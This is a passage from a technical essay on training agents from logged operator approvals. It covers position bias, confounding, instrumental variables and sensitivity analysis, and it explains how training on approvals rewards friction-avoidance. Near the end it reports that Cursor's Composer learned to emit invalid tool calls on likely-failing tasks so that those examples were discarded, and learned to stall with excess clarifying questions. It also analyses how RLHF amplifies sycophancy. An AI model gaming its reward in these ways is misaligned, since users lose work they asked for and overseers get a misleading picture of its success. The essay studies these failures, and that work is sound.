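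Experiments with planted errors can measure $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for permission prompts. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% late, which are estimates of $\beta$. If operators approve 97.1% of harmless commands throughout, $\alpha$ is 0.14 early and 0.02 late, so correcting a late approval rate would mean dividing by 0.02. Even with 10,000 late prompts for one kind of command, the estimated share of harmless commands would have a random error of about eight percentage points, far too large to detect a danger rate of 1%.

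Vardasbi and colleagues tested the affine correction on search data with simulated clicks, where it came closer to the best possible ranking than earlier methods. The simulated clicks followed the model behind the correction, so the test does not show that real people behave as the model assumes. A later paper, *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov, 2021), shows that the correction stays biased, however large the log, if its parameters are wrong. In the example, if operators accept 90% of wrong repairs listed first but the developer believes they accept 80%, the developer would estimate the mediocre repair's quality at 75% instead of 50%.

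Without swaps or planted errors, the parameters are hard to estimate accurately, because that requires knowing which items are good, which is what the correction is meant to find out. The alternative in the 2021 paper is to group items that people examine equally often and look for two clusters of acceptance rates within each group, one for good items and one for bad. In simulations, this method matched or beat the affine correction. But an item's acceptance rate is informative only after many people have seen it, as with a popular web page, and a code change written for one project doesn't get that many viewers.

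### Behaviour that these corrections cannot undo

Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, examines what kinds of behaviour a method like this could correct. Nearly all such methods give each acceptance one score and each non-acceptance another, depending on how the item appeared, and then average the scores. This average is a straight-line function of the acceptance rate, so it can recover quality without bias only if the acceptance rate is itself a straight-line function of quality, as in the affine model.

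This condition can fail when operators choose one repair from several. In a standard economic model of choice, a person considers all the options and picks each with a probability equal to its quality divided by the total quality of the list. If a repair has one rival of quality 0.5, raising its quality from 0 to 0.5 raises its acceptance rate from 0% to 50%, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 17 points. Because this relationship is not linear, no method of this type can guarantee an unbiased estimate. If operators instead read from the top and take the first repair they like, the condition holds, because the chance of reaching a repair depends only on the ones above it. A developer therefore needs to know how operators read the list, which the acceptances alone may not show.

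The alternative is to fit a model of the whole process and estimate examination and quality together. Oosterhuis found no comparable limit on the behaviour this can handle, but also no general guarantee that it finds the right answer. In one of his examples, a system shows four items in two orders, and unlimited data give the exact click rates. In terms of repairs:

| | First place | Second place | Third place | Fourth place |
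|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | A: 90% | B: 64% | C: 40% | D: 5% |
| Other order | B: 80% | A: 72% | D: 20% | C: 10% |

If people always examine the first place, A has a quality of 0.9, B has a quality of 0.8, and people examine the second place 80% of the time. For the other two items and places, the data show only that C is twice as good as D and that people examine the third place four times as often as the fourth. C's quality could be anything from 0.4 to 1, so it could be anywhere from the best to the third best of the four. Showing C or D in one of the top two places would make it possible to work out C's quality.

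### Separating position from quality with two networks

Companies including Airbnb and Yandex handle biased clicks with *two-tower models*. One neural network scores an item from its content and another scores its position or other features of the display. During training, the model adds the two scores to predict clicks,

$$P(\text{click})=\sigma(b_k+s_a),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Afterwards, developers rank items by the content score $s_a$ alone.

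Knowing the sum $b_k+s_a$ is not enough to determine either term. If an agent always lists a certain repair second and operators accept it half the time, $b_k+s_a=0$. A good repair in a bad position ($s_a=1$, $b_k=-1$) fits this result as well as a bad repair in a good position ($s_a=-1$, $b_k=1$). Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, prove that the scores can be identified, apart from a constant that does not affect the order, if enough items appear in more than one position to link all the positions. Even if no item changes position, the scores can be identified approximately if items with similar features appear in different positions and the content score changes smoothly with those features.

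Other researchers had noticed that two-tower models got worse as the system that collected the clicks, called the logging policy, got better. Hager and colleagues looked for the cause by training models on a million simulated search sessions. When the model could represent users' behaviour correctly and the data were enough to determine the scores, the quality of the logging policy made no difference. When the model could not represent that behaviour correctly, a logging policy that favoured certain items for certain positions made the bias worse. In one test, the logging policy used 136 features of each page, but the two-tower model was given only 100 of them.

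Agents could easily create the same problem. Suppose an agent puts the repair a senior engineer recommended at the top of its list, but the training data don't record the recommendation. Operators accept these repairs more often than the recorded features predict. The model attributes the extra acceptances to position, so it undervalues the recommended repairs.

Hager and colleagues also tried inverse propensity weights based on each item's chance of appearing in its position. This removed much of the logging policy's effect when the order was partly random but did nothing when it was fixed. Even with random orders, some bias remained because the model was still wrong. They recommend correcting the model first, which in the example means recording the recommendation.

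### Tests on Baidu's search data

Most evidence for these methods comes from simulated clicks. The largest public test with real clicks uses 1.2 billion sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu and expert ratings of almost 400,000 query-page pairs. The dataset's creators found that four common corrections did no better overall than training on raw clicks. Their tests had flaws, including examination rates taken from a software library instead of from Baidu's users, so *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) repeated and extended them.

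Position bias was clearly present, and four ways of estimating it gave similar results. Models that corrected for it predicted clicks better, but their rankings did not consistently agree better with the experts. When the researchers trained small ranking models on fixed features, the corrections changed the results slightly or not at all, and some made them worse. The choice of features made a larger difference, as did whether the model learned from one page at a time or from whole lists.

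They also trained six language models from scratch. The score below is higher when pages that experts rated relevant are near the top, and a random order scores about 6.7.

| Learning from | Correction for position | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Single pages | None | 7.25 |
| Single pages | Two-tower model | 7.46 |
| Single pages | Inverse propensity scoring | 6.30 |
| Whole lists | None | **8.48** |
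| Whole lists | Inverse propensity scoring | 7.45 |
| Whole lists | Joint estimate of examination and quality | 7.80 |

The single-page model with inverse propensity scoring predicted clicks better than the uncorrected one but ranked pages worse than chance. Each row reports only one model, so luck may account for some of the differences. But BM25, an old formula based on matching words, also ranked pages better than all the researchers' click-trained models, and it is hard to dispute that models could predict clicks well without ranking pages well.

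Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. Users and experts may want different things from a search. The models trained on pages from the top ten results, while the experts also rated pages ranked much lower. Baidu's ranking was already strong, which leaves little to learn from clicks. The corrections also accounted only for position. *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) lists other recorded features that could affect attention, such as a result's height on the screen and whether it is a video or an advertisement.

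The results show that better prediction of responses is a poor test of a position correction. They come from one search engine, so correcting for position may still be useful elsewhere. Developers training an agent would make a similar mistake if they accepted a correction because it predicts approvals more accurately, without checking whether the actions it ranks highest work.

### Which completion programmers accept

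Coding tools show strong order effects too. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a code editor extension that shows two completions from different models, one above the other. Programmers press Tab to accept the top one, Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keep typing. The software randomized the order, so neither position had better code on average. Across 11,604 choices, the 1,642 programmers still took the top completion 86% of the time.

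The median time to accept was six seconds for the top completion and nine for the bottom one. Chi and colleagues conclude from this that people did not press Tab automatically, though six seconds is also enough time to read the top completion and accept it without looking at the other. Their further analysis supports this second explanation. When the two completions were similar, people who chose the bottom one took longer, as they would if they were comparing the two, but people who chose the top one did not. The extra key needed to accept the bottom completion may also have put off some people who had read both.

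Programmers can accept only one of the two completions, so a good one on top lowers the acceptance rate of the one below even if everybody reads both. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the 14% by the 86% and treat the result, 16%, as the bottom completion's examination rate.

Random order prevents the bias from favouring either model, but choices made without comparing still shrink the measured difference between models. Suppose 72% of programmers who accept a completion take the top one without comparing, and the other 28% compare and choose on merit. If the models are equally good on average, programmers take the top completion 72% + 14% = 86% of the time, as observed. A model that wins 70% of real comparisons would then win only 0.5 × 72% + 0.7 × 28% = 55.6% of all choices. By Chi and colleagues' estimates, the best of their ten models would beat the worst about 55% of the time.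 The models may have been that close, or choices made without comparing may have hidden a much larger difference.

A developer could keep only the cases where the programmer chose the bottom completion, since people may accept the top one without comparing. In the invented example, this recovers the 70% exactly but discards 86% of the choices. In real data, it may also over-represent cases where the top completion was plainly bad, because those are most likely to make someone look further.

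Position bias persists when language models replace programmers as judges. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 judge models, all from 2025 or earlier, could predict which code developers had preferred, and most of the models were sensitive to the order of the two options. On code completions from Copilot Arena, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the developer in 68% of the cases where it made the same choice in both orders, but its overall accuracy was 56%. A developer can run a model in both orders and discard the inconsistent answers, but an operator who has already seen the options in one order cannot judge them afresh in the other.

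## Confounding: when hidden circumstances drive both action and response

Copilot Arena could randomize the order of its completions, but companies rarely assign server repairs at random. Operators and agents choose a repair to suit the incident, and the incident also affects whether the repair works. A factor that influences both the choice of action and the outcome is called a *confounder*.

Confounding can mislead a developer even when every case in the log has a correct score, unlike selection bias, which arises because some cases have no score.

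In a well-known example from medicine, early observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women against coronary heart disease, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for prevention. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes how the Women's Health Initiative then ran an observational study and a clinical trial in parallel. In the observational study, heart disease was 40–50% less common among women on the therapy. In the trial, researchers stopped the hormone treatment early because heart disease had become dangerously more common. Women who took hormones outside the trial evidently differed from those who didn't in ways that also affected their risk of heart disease.

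### Mild and severe incidents

The same confounding can occur in a server log. In an invented example, 500 incidents are mild and 500 are severe. Operators see the severity and steer the agent accordingly, so 95% of mild incidents get a quick patch and 95% of severe ones get a root-cause fix. The log records the true outcome of every repair.

| Incidents | Patches | Solved by patches | Fixes | Solved by fixes |
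|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 475 | 95% | 25 | **99%** |
| Severe | 25 | 25% | 475 | **81%** |
| All | 500 | **91.5%** | 500 | 81.9% |

Fixes work better in both groups, but patches look better overall because they mostly went to easy incidents. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Measuring outcomes instead of approvals could correct the ranking in the earlier examples, but here the developer already measures outcomes and still gets the wrong ranking. An agent trained to always patch would solve 60% of incidents, while the operators' mixture of repairs solves 86.7%.

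If the log records severity, the developer can adjust for it. Let $z$ be the severity. The adjustment takes each repair's success rate within each group and averages the rates according to how common the groups are among all incidents:

$$E[y(a)]=\sum_z P(z)\,E[y\mid a,z].$$

This gives 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 25% = 60% for patches and 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 81% = 90% for fixes. Inverse propensity scoring, which weights the usual repair in each group by 1/0.95 and the unusual one by 1/0.05, gives the same answers. The estimate for patches depends heavily on only 25 severe incidents, so its typical error is about four percentage points. Both estimates assume that severity is the only confounder.

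### When the log omits severity

Now suppose the operators learn an incident's severity from a phone call, and the log doesn't include it. Each repair then appears to have a propensity of 0.5, so every record gets a weight of 2, and inverse propensity scoring returns the misleading 91.5% and 81.9%.

No other weighting of this log can solve the problem, because very different facts could produce the same log. Suppose all incidents were equally severe, operators chose repairs by coin toss, and patches really did solve 91.5% of incidents and fixes 81.9%. The log would again contain 500 patches and 500 fixes with the same success rates, but patches would be the better repair. The true success rates are therefore not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data, combined with the stated assumptions, would not determine them. Kallus and Zhou note that doubly robust estimates have the same limitation.

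Developers of language models meet this problem when they route each query to one of several models. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out that if harder queries go to a larger model, the log can make that model look worse than it is. They add that difficulty, user group and routing also confound agent logs, where each early choice changes what the agent sees later.

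### How operators' private knowledge enters the log

As explained earlier, an agent avoids confounding if it chooses its actions using only the recorded context and a random draw. Operators can undo this protection by deciding which tasks the agent gets, telling it what to do, or interrupting it.

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). They tended to give Claude tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or self-contained, and kept most design decisions for themselves. One engineer did some tasks alone because Claude would not have "intrinsic information" about the team's code by default. Comparing Claude's success rate with that of engineers working alone would probably overstate Claude's relative ability, because Claude gets easier tasks.

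Instructions are easier to handle because the log usually contains them. An operator who knows that an incident is severe might tell the agent to find the root cause. If the developer includes this instruction in the context, it no longer confounds the comparison, because two incidents with the same context differ only in the agent's random choice. But if the agent always responds to this instruction with a fix, the log contains no patches to compare with the fixes, so the data lack support.

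Interruptions confound the executed action even when the agent proposes repairs at random. If operators stop patches in severe incidents and carry out other fixes instead, the patches that are executed will mostly be in mild incidents. The developer can still compare incidents by what the agent proposed, but this measures the effect of proposing a repair, which can differ from the effect of carrying it out.

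The operator's skill is another possible confounder. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 28–33% of the time when the user seemed to have at least intermediate expertise. Experts' prompts also led to about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices. A developer who found that longer chains of actions succeed more often might conclude that the agent should work longer without checking in, even if users' expertise explained both the longer chains and the higher success rate.

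Anthropic compared sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation group, and acknowledges that this only partly separates expertise from other differences. A model rates each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so a session that goes badly for other reasons could make the user look less expert.

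### Recording more context

The most direct remedy is to record what operators know. When an override is based on private information, Singh and colleagues recommend adding that information to the recorded patient state. A server log could likewise include the operator's estimate of severity, made before the repair starts.

If a developer adjusts for something the repair affects, such as the number of alerts in the hour after it, the estimate can leave out part of the repair's real benefit.

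Recording the reason for a choice can also help. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on preferences with stated reasons. When the test data differed from the training data, these models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. A reason shows which feature of an option mattered to the person, but it helps with confounding only if the person mentions the hidden circumstance.

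A developer can rarely be sure that the record is complete. Even when the only decision is which model should answer a query, Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough to remove confounding. Recording more detail also splits the log into smaller groups, some of which may contain only one kind of repair.

### Using an imperfect proxy

A log that omits severity may still contain a *proxy*, a recorded variable that reflects the hidden one imperfectly. Suppose an automatic alert labels each incident mild or severe and is right 90% of the time in both groups. Adjusting for the label instead of the true severity gives these estimates:

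| Adjustment | Patches | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| Label that is right 90% of the time | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| Label that is right 95% of the time | 77.4% | 85.5% |
| True severity | 60% | 90% |

Even the better label recovers only eight points of the true 30-point difference, because within each labelled group, patches still went to easier incidents than fixes did. The few severe incidents labelled mild mostly got fixes, and the few mild incidents labelled severe mostly got patches.

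If the developer knows how often the label is wrong, the correction can be exact. Of the solved patches, 406.75 have a mild label and 50.75 a severe one (these are expected numbers, so they need not be whole). Let $m$ and $s$ be the numbers of solved patches in truly mild and truly severe incidents. Then

$$0.9m+0.1s=406.75,\qquad 0.1m+0.9s=50.75,$$

which gives $m=451.25$ and $s=6.25$, the true values. The same calculation for the other records recovers the whole table.

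The developer could estimate the label's accuracy by having engineers investigate a sample of incidents. But the calculation also assumes that, among incidents of the same severity, the label's errors are unrelated to which repair was chosen and whether it worked. This would be false if operators saw and trusted the label.

### Randomly assigned operators as instruments

An *instrument* makes it possible to estimate an action's effect without knowing the confounder. It must influence which action happens, be unrelated to the hidden circumstances, and affect the outcome only through the action. Operator assignment can meet these conditions if a company assigns incidents to operators at random and some operators use more fixes than others.

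The estimated benefit of a fix is then

$$\frac{\text{difference in the share of incidents solved}}{\text{difference in the share of incidents that get a fix}}.$$

Suppose operator A chooses repairs as in the example, operator B uses more fixes in mild incidents, and operator C uses fewer in severe ones.

| Operator | Mild incidents that get a fix | Severe incidents that get a fix | All incidents that get a fix | All incidents solved |
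|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 95% | 50% | 86.7% |
| B | 25% | 95% | 60% | 87.1% |
| C | 5% | 75% | 40% | 81.1% |

Comparing A with B gives a benefit of 0.4/10, or 4 percentage points. Comparing A with C gives 5.6/10, or 56 points. Both results correctly favour fixes, although neither calculation uses severity. But neither matches the average benefit across all incidents, which is 30 points. With the operator as the instrument, each comparison measures the benefit only in incidents where the two operators would choose differently. Those incidents are all mild for A and B and all severe for A and C. This interpretation also assumes that the operator who uses more fixes would use one wherever the other would.

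The method is sensitive to small errors when operators behave similarly, because dividing by a difference of 0.1 multiplies every error by ten. With 1,000 incidents per operator, the comparison of A with B has a typical random error of 15 points. If B also corrects mistakes in the agent's work and so solves an extra 1% of incidents, the estimated benefit rises by 10 points.

When operators override some of the agent's random proposals, the proposals could also serve as an instrument for the executed repair, because random proposals are unrelated to the hidden severity. The remaining risk is that a proposal affects the outcome in some other way, for example if reading a proposed fix helps the operator carry out a better patch.

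### How much hidden influence would change the ranking

If a developer has no instrument and no good proxy, the log can still show how strong a confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Kallus and Zhou use the *marginal sensitivity model*, which limits how far hidden circumstances can change the odds of an action. Let $p$ be the nominal propensity, estimated from the recorded context, and $p^*$ the true propensity given the hidden circumstances as well. The model assumes that

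$$\frac1\Gamma\le\frac{p^*/(1-p^*)}{p/(1-p)}\le\Gamma.$$

If $\Gamma=1$, there is no hidden confounding. If $\Gamma=2$, hidden circumstances can at most double or halve the odds of the action.

In the server log, $p=0.5$ for both repairs, so the correct weight for each record, $1/p^*$, lies between $1+1/\Gamma$ and $1+\Gamma$. The least favourable case for patches gives every successful patch the smallest weight and every failed one the largest. Kallus and Zhou normalise the weights, dividing by their sum. The least favourable case then divides a repair's odds of success by $\Gamma$, and the most favourable case multiplies them by $\Gamma$. The recorded odds are 0.915/0.085 = 10.76 for patches and 0.819/0.181 = 4.52 for fixes. The ranges for the two repairs meet when

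$$\frac{10.76}{\Gamma}=4.52\,\Gamma,$$

which gives $\Gamma\approx1.54$. Above this value, the log no longer shows which repair is better. A hidden factor this strong need only raise the chance of a patch from 50% to 61% in some incidents and lower it to 39% in others. In the example, severity moves the chance to 95% or 5%, so the true shift in the odds is 19.

Dorn and Guo (2021) show in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* that bounds like these are wider than necessary, because they allow hidden propensities that contradict the data. Half of the incidents in the log got patches, so the correct weights for the patch records must average 2, but the least favourable case at $\Gamma=1.54$ gives them an average of 1.73. Requiring an average of 2 raises the threshold in the example to 0.181/0.085, or about 2.13.

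| $\Gamma$ | Patches, normalised bounds | Fixes, normalised bounds | Patches, sharp bounds | Fixes, sharp bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 81.9% | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| 1.54 | 87–94% | 75–87% | 89–93% | 77–85% |
| 2.13 | 83–96% | 68–91% | 87–94% | 72–87% |
| 19 | 36–99.5% | 19–99% | 48–96% | 43–90% |

At the true value of 19, even the sharp bounds are too wide to rank the repairs. They do include the correct rates of 60% and 90%, and they give the developer reason not to trust the 91.5%.

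The developer still has to choose $\Gamma$, because it cannot be estimated from the log. Kallus and Zhou suggest asking whether the hidden factor could affect the choice of action as much as a recorded one does, such as a patient's age. This could be badly misleading when operators act mostly on private knowledge. If the strongest recorded factor in the server log multiplied the odds of a patch by 1.3, a developer who set $\Gamma$ to 1.3 would confidently choose patches, even though the operators' private knowledge affected the odds far more.

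Kallus and Zhou use the bounds to train a new policy that departs from an existing baseline policy only if it does better in the worst case that $\Gamma$ allows. They prove that if $\Gamma$ is large enough to cover the real confounding, the new policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as data accumulate. In a partly simulated case study based on the hormone data, their method improved on the baseline, while methods that assumed no hidden confounding did harm.

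The outcome therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline. With $\Gamma=2$ and their normalised bounds, a server agent that starts by always fixing would keep fixing, and one that starts by always patching would keep patching. The method protects the first agent from a harmful change but also prevents the second from making a helpful one.

Later work makes such methods more precise. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives explicit formulas for sharp bounds and a more efficient way to estimate them. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines the same sensitivity model with doubly robust scores. Both methods use the data better but still need a value for $\Gamma$.

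Long tasks widen the range further. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same limit on the odds to sequences of decisions. With a nominal propensity of 0.5 at each step, the largest possible weight for one decision is $\Gamma$ times the smallest. If hidden circumstances can change the odds by a factor of up to 1.1 at each of 20 steps, the largest possible weight for the whole task is about 6.7 times the smallest ($1.1^{20}$).

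### Confounding in preference data and reward models

Researchers have begun to look for confounding in the preference data that developers use to train language models. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that such data reflect emotions, social norms and cultural context that a text prompt cannot fully describe. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, focus on the rater's state, such as stress during a long period of distressing work. In their model, a rater in state $s$ who sees a prompt $x$ prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability

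$$\sigma\big(r(x,y\mid s)-r(x,y'\mid s)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score the rater would give each answer in that state and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

Suppose calm raters are indifferent between a warm answer and a plain one, and stress adds 1 to the score of warm answers only. Stressed raters then choose the warm answer 73% of the time. If 40% of the labels come from stressed raters, 59% of all labels favor the warm answer, and collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't change that figure. Shared working conditions can also make raters' errors similar. If the errors in 1,000 labels have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, the labels carry only about as much information as 20 independent ones.

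Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they have no evidence yet that it affects any deployed model. Testing it will be difficult because datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier. A rater's state is a confounder only if it is also related to which answers the rater sees. Assigning answers to raters at random would break that connection but not remove the 59%, because the raters would still be stressed.

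The formula also shows an advantage of comparing two answers. If stress makes a rater equally more generous to both, the extra generosity cancels out. This doesn't happen when an operator approves or rejects a single action. If operators approve almost anything during an outage, and the agent proposes mostly restarts during outages, restarts will get a higher approval rate even if operators would approve other repairs just as readily then.

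Several researchers propose correcting reward models with causal methods. Frauen and colleagues point to a method by Xia and colleagues that uses instruments to remove confounding during alignment. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends instruments for a different problem, reward models that favour long, heavily formatted or confident answers. It may be hard to find an instrument that changes the quality of an answer without changing its length, format or tone. The paper calls the problem confounding, but its diagram shows these features as consequences of the answer. A developer might want to ignore an answer's length, but unlike severity, which explains the choice of a repair, length does not explain why the model gave that answer.

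*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adapts direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The adapted version did better than the standard ones on benchmark datasets, but higher scores do not show that it removed confounders nobody recorded. Testing that would require data in which the researchers know the hidden factor or have assigned the actions at random.

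### What the operator intended to do

An operator's private knowledge makes the log harder to interpret, but it can also help the agent. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that the action an operator intends to take can reveal circumstances the agent can't observe, even when the operator makes worse decisions than the agent.

In their simulated example, a physician repeatedly decides whether to give a patient a drug. The physician knows the patient's hormone level, mood and wealth, while the agent sees only the hormone level. All three affect whether the drug helps. From the probabilities in the example, the chance of a good result at a single visit is:

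| Hormone level | Always the same treatment | Physician's choice | Opposite of the physician's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 25% | **85%** |
| High | 45% | 15% | **75%** |

An agent that can't see the hidden facts can do little better than choose at random, because giving the drug and withholding it look equally good. The physician uses the hidden facts but consistently draws the wrong conclusion from them, so an agent that knows what the physician intends to do can do the opposite and get much better results.

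Over many simulated visits, the physician earned a total reward of 4,649, while choosing treatments at random earned 12,147. An agent that knew each treatment's exact average effect but ignored the physician earned 12,162. An agent that saw the physician's intended treatment before choosing earned 19,650. When Zhang and Bareinboim limited how often the agent could use the physician's intention, the benefit fell roughly in proportion, and an agent that could use it at most half of the time earned 15,580.

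Knowing the operator's intention provably never lowers the best result the agent can achieve, since the agent can ignore it. The intention adds nothing when the operator decides only from information the agent also has. An operator with private knowledge can therefore remain useful after the agent has finished learning, and a low success rate alone does not justify removing that operator.

The example is extreme, and few real operators are so reliably wrong. In the server incidents, the operators' intentions are useful in a more ordinary way:

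| Operator intends | Patch would solve | Fix would solve |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.5% | 98.1% |
| Fix | 28.5% | 81.9% |

A fix is better in both rows, by 6.6 points when the operator intends a patch and by 53.4 points when the operator intends a fix. If fixes take a long time to review, an agent with access to the operator's intention can reserve them for the incidents where they help most.

An ordinary log contains only the 91.5% and the 81.9%, because operators carry out what they intend. To estimate the other two figures, the developer has to ask for the operator's intention first and then choose the repair at random. As with the exploration described earlier, this risks giving some incidents a worse repair. The operator should also answer before seeing the agent's proposal, because automation bias could otherwise lead them to copy it. If operators learn how the agent uses their answers,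 they may answer differently, so the developer would have to repeat the experiment from time to time.

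## How training on responses teaches agents to avoid friction

Training on operators' responses changes the agent so that it gets better responses. This leads to an argument that such training can teach an agent to avoid friction instead of doing its work well:

1. Operators' responses depend on friction as well as correctness.
2. Training changes the agent in ways that raise the expected response.
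3. Lowering friction is sometimes easier than being right.
4. Training can therefore favour actions that merely pass.

The invented server agent satisfies all three premises. If it learned to make fixes that work 99% of the time instead of 90%, operators would still approve only 70% of them because the review is long, so its reward would not rise. Switching to patches would raise its approval rate by 28 percentage points. Whether real operators and real training behave this way needs to be tested empirically.

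### Lower ratings for an assistant that disagrees

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one chatbot that differed only in their instructions. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement, told a second to be mildly sycophantic (agreeable and flattering) and a third to be strongly so, and gave the fourth no such instruction. On a benchmark where a user kept pressing for a different answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

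Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 get feedback on emails they had written. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the uninstructed one. This supports the claim that responses depend on friction, because being contradicted is annoying even when the other side is right.

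However, the participants were discussing contested opinions and their own writing, so the study does not show them choosing a wrong answer over a right one. The final emails were about equally good with every version. Neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the uninstructed one, which suggests that flattery may stop raising ratings beyond some point. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so a small advantage could easily have gone undetected.

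### When training amplifies a behaviour

Training does not make every well-liked behaviour more common to the same degree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a model learns to maximise a reward based on people's preferences. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting version $\pi_{\text{base}}$. If training finds the best solution, the new model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

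$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes. Let $g$ be 1 if a response shows some behaviour and 0 otherwise. The behaviour's frequency then changes by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{E\big[e^{\beta r}\big]},$$

with both quantities calculated for the starting model. Training makes the behaviour more common exactly when it goes together with a higher $e^{\beta r}$.

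If the server agent's reward is 0.98 for a patch and 0.70 for a fix, training multiplies the odds of a patch by $e^{0.28\beta}$. An agent that proposes each half the time before training will propose the patch 57% of the time after training at $\beta=1$ and 94% at $\beta=10$. An agent that never proposed a patch before training would not start, because the covariance would be zero.

A behaviour can also spread even when its average reward is lower than the alternative's. Suppose a faulty reward model scores every fix 0.70 and most patches 0.50, but gives one patch in ten a score of 2. Patches then average 0.65, and very weak training ($\beta=0.1$) makes them slightly rarer. With stronger training ($\beta=5$), the few inflated scores push patches above 98% of proposals. A developer who checked only average scores would miss this.

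In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards were often higher for agreeing with a user's false belief, and that this predicted which way behaviour drifted. Their remedy subtracts just enough reward from agreement to stop it from becoming more common. For the server agent, a penalty of 0.28 on patches would keep their share at 50%. But the developer has to know which behaviour to penalise, and the method only prevents that behaviour from rising above its starting level.

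### Two shortcuts in Composer's training

One of the two shortcuts Composer learned while training on real users involved tool calls, which it often has to make, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded examples with invalid calls. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward.

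Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a hard task with a 20% chance of success, an attempt earns −0.6 on average. Training therefore makes attempts less likely, and since the probabilities must add up to one, the broken calls become more likely even though they earn no reward. On an easy task with an 80% chance of success, an attempt earns 0.6 on average, so the agent keeps attempting it. If half the tasks are hard and half are easy, the true success rate falls from 50% to 40%, but the success rate in the remaining records rises from 50% to 80%.

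The team fixed this by keeping broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, any attempt with some chance of success is better.

Accidental bad calls in long tasks need a different remedy, because one error among hundreds of valid calls barely changes the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools. The hint shifts a teacher model's probabilities towards valid tools, and Cursor trains Composer towards those probabilities for that turn only.

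The other shortcut Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, Composer would have made far fewer edits. The team noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward, but Jackson and colleagues do not explain how.

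One possible fix is to penalize questions. Suppose an edit earns a reward of 1 if the user keeps it and −1 otherwise. If a question earns 0, asking is better whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of being kept. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, that threshold falls to 35%. Ideally, the penalty would match the burden of the interruption on the user, because a higher one would lead the agent to guess when it should ask.

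A zero reward for holding back makes more sense for Cursor's Tab model than for an agent because, as Jackson and colleagues note, sometimes nobody could predict what the programmer will do next. The programmer can carry on without a suggestion, but someone who has handed a task to an agent still needs the edit.

Both of Composer's shortcuts show that avoiding a bad score can be easier for an agent than doing the task well. They are not evidence that users preferred an easy wrong action to a difficult right one, because the broken calls exploited a fault in the data pipeline and the questions added friction for the user.

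### Do real users expose the failures?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training in production gives a model more to exploit, but argue that exploits are harder to get away with there. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted exploit "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition.

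They also report an A/B test of Composer 1.5. Agent edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. These results from real work are encouraging, but the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and the shorter delay may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. The edit and message measures also depend on what users notice. According to the post, even the excess of clarifying questions was found through monitoring, and the post does not mention complaints.

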